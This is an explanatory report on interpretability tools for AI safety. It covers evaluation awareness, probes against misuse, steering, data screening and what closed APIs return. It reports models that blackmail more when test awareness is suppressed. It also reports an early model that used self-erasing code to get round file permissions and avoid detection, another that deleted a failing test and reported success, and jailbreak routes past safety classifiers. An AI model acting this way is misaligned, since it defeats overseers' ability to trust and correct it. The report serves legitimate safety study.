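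In all three models, some of the good behaviour depended on evaluation awareness. The experiments may understate how much, because they did not fully suppress that awareness. When Anthropic used an activation oracle to check the altered Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario, it still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. In a later experiment, Anthropic removed 28 directions related to tests from a Claude model in a blackmail scenario. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

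Editing a model's written reasoning gives similar results. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment the company ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The model's rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed passages in which it speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages.

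Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview showed evaluation awareness without writing about it. Researchers took conversations from automated audits, removed those that openly mentioned testing, and ran a verbaliser on the activations at the start of each of the model's turns. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and clear signs in 7.6 per cent. Apollo Research splits the clear cases into 6.5 per cent unspoken and 0.8 per cent spoken; the rest presumably showed both. Someone who read only the output would therefore have missed most of the clear cases. In transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the rate was about 0.3 per cent of turns.

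Nearly 29 per cent of the audit conversations contained at least one sign of unspoken awareness, which is higher than the share of individual turns that did.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a higher figure, 16 per cent, for a different model, Opus 4.6, and with a different way of counting. The figure comes from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files. Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. The corresponding figures are 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent on real conversations with users.

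To get these numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. If the points were independent, a mention in about 1 in 300 descriptions would produce the 16 per cent figure. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions, which rules out comparing the 16 per cent with Mythos Preview's 6.5 per cent.

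These measurements let Anthropic report roughly how much its models' good test results depended on evaluation awareness, but it does not say that the measurements led it to change any model.

The problem has continued in newer models. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always state. It also reports that when the model takes reckless actions for a user, its internals indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness of being evaluated in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

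OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a related behaviour it calls verbalised metagaming, in which the model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less dependable. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra is harder to monitor this way, which makes methods that read activations more valuable to the company.

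### Deciding on release

The best-documented release decision also concerns Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw early signs of strong capabilities, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Testing then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Mainly for that reason, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

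The same card has more than 30 pages on the model's internals, some of it alarming. In one episode, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file to get round the restriction and made the code erase itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version, and it does not cite findings of this kind as a reason for restricting the release.

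Behavioural evidence is easier to use than interpretability findings when deciding whether to release a model. A working attack on a browser proves that the model can attack browsers, but a colleague who wants to launch on time can dispute a feature labelled "strategic manipulation", because the label is an interpretation of the model's activations. Still, the lack of a blocked release doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its internal findings. Suppressing evaluation awareness could have revealed a much more dangerous model, but in the published cases misbehaviour increased only moderately.

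Model behaviour also led Anthropic to change its risk rating later. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released the models.

### Monitoring the released model

After release, developers can use probes to look for rare but serious misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The rarity causes trouble even for a good probe. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a probe has 90 per cent recall (it catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones) and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It catches 9 harmful requests and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

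(10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001) = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A developer that blocked everything the probe flagged would turn away about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it needs a second check. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier looks only at the flagged requests, catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 8 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones remain flagged, and the slower classifier has run on only 0.1 per cent of the traffic. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes; if both misclassify the same requests, the second check helps less.

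Google DeepMind developed a system of this kind to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe reads a middle layer while the model processes the user's prompt. Long prompts were the main difficulty, because a harmful request can be one sentence in close to a million tokens of pasted code. A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so that sentence barely affects the result. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They could train it on short prompts alone; in their experiments, training on long ones took 22 times the resources.

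The error rates below are for the simple probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt itself.

| Test set | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Longer conversations about security | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
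| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Requests that build up over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests that another model disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

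The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, Flash. Kramár and colleagues combine the errors into one score, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe's error score was 2.64 per cent and Flash's was 2.04 per cent. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 per cent to Flash. This gave a lower error score than either alone, though the margins of error are wide, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

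The false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent in the table means 7,000 wrongly flagged requests in every million, seven times as many as in the example above. A determined attacker who wraps the request in a story also gets past the probe about two times in five. The work nevertheless informed the probes that Google has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic reached a similar design for its safeguard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through code, or by having the model answer in riddles that look harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. The new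 classifier was more robust but needed 50 per cent more computation. They then put a linear probe in front of it.

The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. It smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. Including the probe in the final score helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

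Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores live requests without affecting what users see. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that reads prompt and reply together. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Nobody outside the company knows what proportion of requests is harmful, but if it were only 10 in a million, as in the example above, at least 490 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes.

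Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness, but none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The evidence that the probe made the system safer is weak, because the earlier single classifier had shown only two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. The probe did not reduce refusals compared with the two-stage version before it, which refused 0.036 per cent of production traffic, but it clearly cut computation, by about eightfold over that version.

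Both systems check for harms that the developer chose to monitor, so neither would detect the bank's assistant giving worse loan advice to poorer customers. If a cloud host runs the model in accounts that the developer can't access, the host has to run the probe.

### What holds developers back

Release schedules leave little time for this work. Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the one for Mythos 5 in June. Each new model needs its own SAEs, steering vectors and verbalisers, or at least a check that the old ones still work. Researchers therefore start on early checkpoints and often finish after the model has changed. Anthropic ran its white-box analyses of Mythos Preview on several earlier versions and warns that the final model may behave differently. The suppression experiment used an early version and slightly different scenarios from the main audit.

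A linear probe takes little enough compute to run on all traffic, but an NLA doesn't. So developers monitor all traffic for the few problems they have thought of, and search a small sample of transcripts for unexpected ones. They can easily miss a problem that is both rare and unforeseen.

Findings are often uncertain. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. In another case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of the tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for graders. Anthropic leans towards trusting the verbaliser and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. This guess is reasonable but would be a weak basis for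 delaying a launch.

A developer who changes a feature may not get the obvious effect, even when researchers agree on what the feature represents. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords that it had no permission to use. Turning down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, but so did turning it up, because the model then recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and only a large one suppressed it. Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" emotions made destructive actions more frequent, apparently because the model spent less time deliberating first.

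A developer with a good probe for deception may also be tempted to penalise the model in training whenever the probe fires. But the model's activations may then shift until the probe no longer detects the deception, as in the experiments described earlier. The probe's score would look the same as if the model had stopped deceiving. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model has a section on "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it.

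Avoiding direct training on the probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model, of which 20 are honest and 80 deceptive, and a probe that misses a tenth of the deceptive ones and never flags an honest one. Discarding every flagged version leaves 20 honest and 8 deceptive versions, which raises the honest share from 20 to 71 per cent. The probe can't tell which of the remaining 28 are deceptive, because it has passed all of them. For that, the developer needs a detector that wasn't used in the selection and that makes different mistakes.

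## How fine-tuners and users of open-weight models can act

A company that downloads an open-weight model can read and change its weights and activations, as a foundation developer can with its own model. It usually lacks the original training data and early checkpoints, so it can't trace an inherited fault to its source, but it controls every later step. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through a hosted service chooses the fine-tuning data and sees the outputs, but can't see the activations. The options open to the bank's software vendor depend on which kind of company it is.

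### What fine-tuning services still offer

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and on July 2 it stopped taking jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on October 23. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer wrote that only GPT-4.1 variants accepted supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and only o4-mini accepted reinforcement learning. If that customer was right, those who still have access can probably fine-tune only the two larger GPT-4.1 models, and only on example answers. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test outputs, to close on November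 30.

Amazon Bedrock still offers fine-tuning of several closed models, and Google has offered tuning of some Gemini models through its cloud. Services like these typically give the customer a model to query and report its error on the training examples and on a held-out set. A falling error means that the model has learned to imitate the examples, but the error would fall in the same way if training on wrong medical advice made the model malicious.

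Some hosts fine-tune open-weight models and let the customer download the result. A vendor that uses one of these can do everything described next.

### Screening the data before training

Anyone with a model's weights can use Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) to look for harmful training examples before they do any damage. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. Software can extract one from a written description of the trait. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe the method in *Steer Like the LLM*. For a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes 20 questions, along with five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model being studied answers every question ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers for each kind of instruction. A judge model discards answers that didn't follow the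 instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as for an ordinary steering vector.

To screen a training example with prompt x and answer y, the vendor also has the untuned model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt. It then computes

score = (ā(x, y) − ā(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

where ā is the activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A high score means that the example would pull the model further towards the trait than it already leans. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some prompts, such as an angry complaint, shift the activations whatever the reply. The vendor can then read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the bad ones, or drop a whole batch.

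The method can find examples that look harmless to a person or a text filter, but it checks only for traits that someone has thought to describe. It also fits the bank's problem poorly, because "gives poor advice to customers who sound short of money" is a relation between the customer and the reply, not a trait like "gives poor advice". The vendor would have to score its conversations for poor advice and then compare the scores for richer and poorer customers.

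Some harmful training data looks harmless to people who read it. In subliminal learning, for example, a model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Over the first 1,000 steps of training, the second model's activations grew more similar to the vector for the first model's trait. In a control model trained on numbers from a neutral source, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. A vendor that saves checkpoints could measure this similarity during training and stop if the activations start to shift in a worrying direction.

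A fine-tuner who checks for a trait by measuring how far a model's activations have shifted along a concept direction would need a control. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a liking for owls down a line of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The models' activations shifted along the direction that separates owls from dolphins, but they shifted about as far along a decoy direction, constructed in the same way but without any contrast between concepts. Without the decoy, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary drift for a trait.

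### Limiting what the model learns from the data

Sometimes the vendor can't discard the troublesome data, because the same conversations teach the model something it needs. Two methods change the training instead.

In preventative steering, a fine-tuner adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. This is meant to stop the model from acquiring the trait, even though the vector pushes it towards that trait during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Training changes weights only where doing so reduces the error, and the vector already supplies the shift. Once the vector is removed, the model should show the trait about as much as it did before fine-tuning.

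Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), or CAFT, does the opposite arithmetic. It starts by finding directions that stand for the unwanted concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then deletes them from the activations throughout training:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. Since the later layers never receive anything along v̂, the model can't reduce its error by using the concept, and has to fit the data in some other way. The finished model runs without the deletion. CAFT's developers reported that it greatly reduced emergent misalignment with no change to the training data.

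Both methods require modifying the model's activations during training, which no customer of a closed-model service can do. They are also still mostly research tools. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that preventative steering is not commonly used to train production models.

### Comparing the model before and after

After training, the vendor holds two sets of weights and can run the same text through both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that even text unrelated to the fine-tuning reveals what the model learned. They took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and, for each of the first five token positions j, computed

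δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

at the middle layer. They then read δ_j in two ways. One was to insert it into a prompt that makes the model name the nearest word. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The other was to add δ_j to the model's activations as it answered unrelated requests, which exaggerated whatever it had learned. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

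The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 20 of these on false facts and took the other 13 from earlier experiments, in which the models had learned bad advice, a hidden preference or a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models when it had the activation results and could ask five questions, and for 82 per cent when it had the activation results but could ask none. An agent that could only chat with the models before and after fine-tuning identified the subject for 39 per cent, with 50 questions. The agent with activation results and five questions gave correct detailed answers for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the chat-only agent.

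These results make the method look better than it is, as Minder and colleagues warn. The traces seem to come from overfitting, with the model learning to keep a subject active all the time because every training example shared it. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no readable traces. Training on a specialist field left fainter traces than training on a single subject, and the bank's fine-tuning probably belongs in this group because its conversations cover many topics in one industry. CAFT had little effect on the traces, but this isn't evidence against its effect on misalignment.

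The vendor also already knows that it trained on banking conversations, so it would learn something only if the comparison turned up a surprise, such as words about gambling. The method is more useful to a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger and wants to know what it was trained on. The company may be unable to find the exact model it was fine-tuned from, but an earlier ancestor may be enough. In tests on five false facts and two model families, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chatbot with the original base model.

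If the comparison reveals a fault, the vendor can change the data. Mixing in unrelated text is easy and may also make the model better at everything else. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the base model's, two of the three models they examined predicted ordinary text more accurately. But the model may also learn less of what the vendor wanted. One small Llama model lost its traces quickly but learned fewer of the facts.

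### Whether steering beats a prompt

The vendor could now add probes and steering vectors to the finished model. Steering is a doubtful choice, though, because a sentence in the system prompt may work better.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the best-known comparison. It tests how well each method can make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the score is

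3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that clearly expresses the concept but barely addresses the instruction scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. Steering hard enough to garble the text scores nothing. On average, prompting scored 0.894, fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA, a cheap method that trains small additions to the weights) scored 0.615, and SAE features scored 0.165.

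Later methods narrowed the gap, and one overtook prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte, who work at Nokia Bell Labs, noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They trained vectors, with a strength that varies by token, to imitate the changes that a successful prompt makes. Their comparison on 500 concepts per model shows how much the choice of steering method matters:

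| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector at one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, with strength varying by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

SAEs did badly partly because researchers had picked the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features responding to a concept in the input often have little influence on the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and came close to LoRA, but still did worse than prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful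 in research than in production.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma 2. Like AxBench, it scored fluency, but it also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. No steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, the winner in the table, had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. The damage also grew when users wrote in languages other than English. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its benefit in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the difference-of-averages method kept 46 per cent. A bank whose customers write in several languages would have reason to prefer the prompt.

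The original recipe for persona vectors produces traits less strongly than prompting does. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 34.8 out of 100 for expressing evil, sycophancy and hallucination when its replies were as coherent as those from prompting, which scored 71.6. Their own method scored 83.9. These figures aren't evidence against using a persona vector to screen data, which is a separate use.

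Vectors extracted without training, such as a difference of averages, require the least access, but they steer weakly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared extracted and trained vectors on 18 models and nine behaviours. The trained vectors scored 0.68, and the best extracted ones scored 0.17. Training took only 400 instructions and 200 steps, which is easy for anyone who has the weights, but it requires gradients. So even if a host let customers add vectors at one layer, those customers would get the weaker form of steering unless the host also trained the vectors for them.

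The vendor would still want internal methods for some jobs, such as detection. On AxBench's other task, recognising whether a text contains a concept, a simple difference-of-averages detector had an AUC of 0.942, against 0.929 for asking a language model. The lead is small, but the detector takes far less compute to run. The vendor would also want internal methods for the comparison by Minder and colleagues, because nobody can write a prompt about a fault they don't suspect.

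Steering can also make a prompt more effective. When Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 85.7 per cent with the prompt alone and 93.1 per cent with the prompt plus a trained vector at one layer. On Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but the text became less coherent. A vector added by the vendor's software also stays in place whatever the user types, whereas a user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its system prompt.

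For the bank's assistant, the vendor might start by instructing it to give everyone the same advice, then test it on paired messages from richer and poorer customers. If the advice still differs, the vendor could fit a probe for financial distress and send the conversations it flags to a second check or a person. Deleting the direction for financial distress would be cruder, because the assistant would treat everyone alike but might no longer detect when a customer needs to hear about payment holidays.

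Vendors should apply any steering after the last round of fine-tuning, or at least repeat their tests after that round. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of five open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them. The edits to the weights survived, but in some runs the old behaviour came back anyway. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that the fix still works.

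### Public tools and the models they cover

Few vendors employ interpretability researchers. Orgad and colleagues write that having to understand model internals and specialised libraries is a barrier to adoption, especially when simpler methods exist. Free tools lower that barrier unevenly.

NNsight is a Python library for reading and overwriting activations, which a vendor can use for probes, steering and before-and-after comparisons. It works with most open-weight models that run in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. A companion service runs some large models for researchers who lack the hardware.

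SAEs and circuit tracing depend much more on the choice of model, because someone has to train SAEs or transcoders for that model first. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) adds SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. People can look up what a feature responds to on the Neuronpedia website without installing anything. The menu on its *Gemma-2-2B-IT* page also offers steering, SAE evaluations and a circuit tracer. Open circuit tracers work best on small models with public transcoders, such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

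A vendor that starts from Gemma 3 therefore gets a ready-made catalogue of features, while one that picks a larger or newer model may have to train its own SAEs. The Gemma catalogue describes the original weights, and results on transferring SAEs are mixed, so the vendor should check it again after fine-tuning. Using existing SAEs takes modest computing power. Jørgensen and Hansen ran most of their labelling experiments within 24 hours on a single server with H100 chips, and some fit on one high-end gaming card.

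Steering often works less well than prompting, and large models often lack SAEs, so most vendors would do best to start with data screening, probes and a comparison of the base and fine-tuned weights. None of these requires a public catalogue.

### What customers of a fine-tuning service can still use

If the vendor fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, it can still apply any finding that calls for a change to the training data. In inoculation prompting, for example, the vendor adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the suspect training examples and leaves it out at deployment. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, training on them is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that one sentence substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. The method resembles preventative steering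 but uses a sentence instead of a vector.

*Conditional misalignment* reports that such fixes can make the bad behaviour appear only in response to a trigger instead of removing it. A model that has learned to misbehave when a prompt calls it evil may do so again when given a similar prompt. The vendor should therefore test its model on prompts that resemble the training examples, with and without the added sentence, as well as on ordinary questions.

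Fine-tuners can also train the model on something harmless before the risky data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tried this on GPT-4.1 and on the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. In one GPT-4.1 test, the risky data was a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which is harmless in itself but can cause emergent misalignment. Four kinds of harmless training beforehand all lowered average misalignment, but only training the model to recognise its own writing improved all four measures.

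The vendor can also use an open-weight model as a stand-in. It could compute persona vectors on a Qwen model, for example, score its banking conversations with them, and send OpenAI only the conversations that passed. For a fuller test, it could fine-tune the stand-in on the whole dataset and compare the model's activations before and after. If the stand-in picks up an unintended trait, the vendor can search the data for the cause before paying OpenAI for fine-tuning.

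The evidence that a stand-in predicts the behaviour of a closed model is indirect. Emergent misalignment appears in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen models after similar kinds of bad data, which suggests that a rehearsal would catch the most glaring problems, but details carry over less well. In the self-recognition experiments, self-recognition training also gave the lowest average misalignment on Qwen for aesthetic preferences and for risky financial advice. But training Qwen first on correct financial or medical answers made it more misaligned after the risky financial advice, even though the same kinds of data had been the best at repairing an already misaligned model. A vendor that tested only the repair on its stand-in could easily choose the wrong training for prevention.

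Subliminal learning is the clearest case where a stand-in fails, because the effect largely disappears when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it have different base models. If the vendor used GPT-4.1 to write practice conversations and then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, a hidden trait could pass to the fine-tuned model, but a Qwen model trained on the same conversations would not show it. The vendor can reduce this risk by having a model from a different family write the data.

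Once the service has trained the model, the vendor can only compare outputs by asking the old and new versions the same questions. Minder and colleagues' chat-only agent had the same limit, and even with 50 questions it missed the subject of the fine-tuning in 61 per cent of cases. A vendor that knows its own data and is looking for a particular fault should do better.

Correcting the fault is harder. In OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a few hundred correct examples restored normal behaviour, and a customer can supply those examples. But a vendor on OpenAI's self-serve platform will lose the ability to train on them in January 2027. It could instead rewrite the system prompt, filter the replies, or move the assistant to a model whose weights it holds.

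## What companies that only use an API can do

The bank can send text to its assistant and get text back, but it can't retrain the model or look inside it. The developer decides what else to return with the text, and developers have recently been returning less.

### What the main APIs return

Companies that use the leading closed models are losing access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't return them and doesn't let customers change the temperature. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message from earlier GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, still lists token probabilities as an optional output, so a company has to check each model separately.

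Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* once promoted token probabilities as a way to check how well retrieved documents support an answer. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt complained that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on newer models. The reply was that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's API ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns an empty field for them.

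The bank loses less from this than it might seem, because these models reason before they answer. The chance that the assistant says "No" is

p(No) = Σ_c p(c) · p(No | c)

where c runs over all the chains of thought the model might write. A token probability gives p(No | c) for the one chain it did write, and once the model has reasoned its way to an answer, that figure is often close to 0 or 1. The bank wants to know p(No), which it can estimate by asking the same question many times.

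Customers can't read the full reasoning either. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, which customers of the newest models have to request. The API returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which the customer sends back with the next message. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the reply may lead to a refusal. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5 and 3, with optional summaries and an encrypted record. OpenAI also offers an encrypted copy.

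API providers now give customers more safety information. Since June 2026, OpenAI's customers have been able to get moderation scores for the prompt and the reply along with the reply. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a reply, the customer receives a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that such a refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so a company that monitors only its error rate will miss it. Anthropic suggests retrying the request on another Claude model. A bank that does this also needs to test the second model, because some of its customers will be talking to it.

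OpenAI also gives customers conclusions drawn from reasoning they can't see. Its system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions, for example when it handles sensitive data or deletes something. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an alert that gives the customer a category, such as "potentially_unintended_data_access", and the identifiers of the request, but no transcript. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may have finished the action before the alert arrives. The review doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API.

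This monitoring depends partly on the chain of thought, which OpenAI acknowledges is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. The customer can't check the reasoning, so it can't tell which alerts are wrong or how many problems the system misses.

### Why developers withhold the internals

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that token probabilities can give away part of a closed model. A model's last step multiplies its final activations h, a vector of width d, by a matrix W to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

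z = W h

OpenAI's Ada model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but a width of only 1,024. Its lists of 50,000 logits could therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways. Someone who collects more than 1,024 of these lists and sets them side by side gets a matrix

Q = W H

where each column of H holds the final activations for one prompt. The rank of Q, the number of independent directions in it, equals the model's width. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, finds the rank and also recovers W, up to an unknown d × d matrix that mixes its columns.

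The API returned only a few of the highest probabilities, but it also let customers add a bias to the logit of any token. Carlini and colleagues used large biases to push other tokens into the top few, read off their probabilities and then corrected for the bias. They extracted the final layers of Ada and another OpenAI model, Babbage, for under $20. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact width, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI restricted the use of biases together with probabilities.

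The attack shows that a full list of logits amounts to access to the final layer's activations, though it revealed nothing about earlier layers. A linear probe on the final layer computes w·h, where h is the layer's activations. Because h can be recovered from the logits, z, a customer could fit the same probe directly to z. With only a few probabilities per query, this would have taken hundreds of queries per token, too many for customers to use it for monitoring.

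Developers also worry about distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The output text shows which token the original picked at each step, and token probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. Written reasoning is even more useful for training because it contains the intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also argues that distillation is a safety risk because copied models can acquire dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards.

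A user could get Claude to decrypt and print an encrypted block of its reasoning by editing the messages before the block. Anthropic's API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before such a block have changed. This rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on some other recent models.

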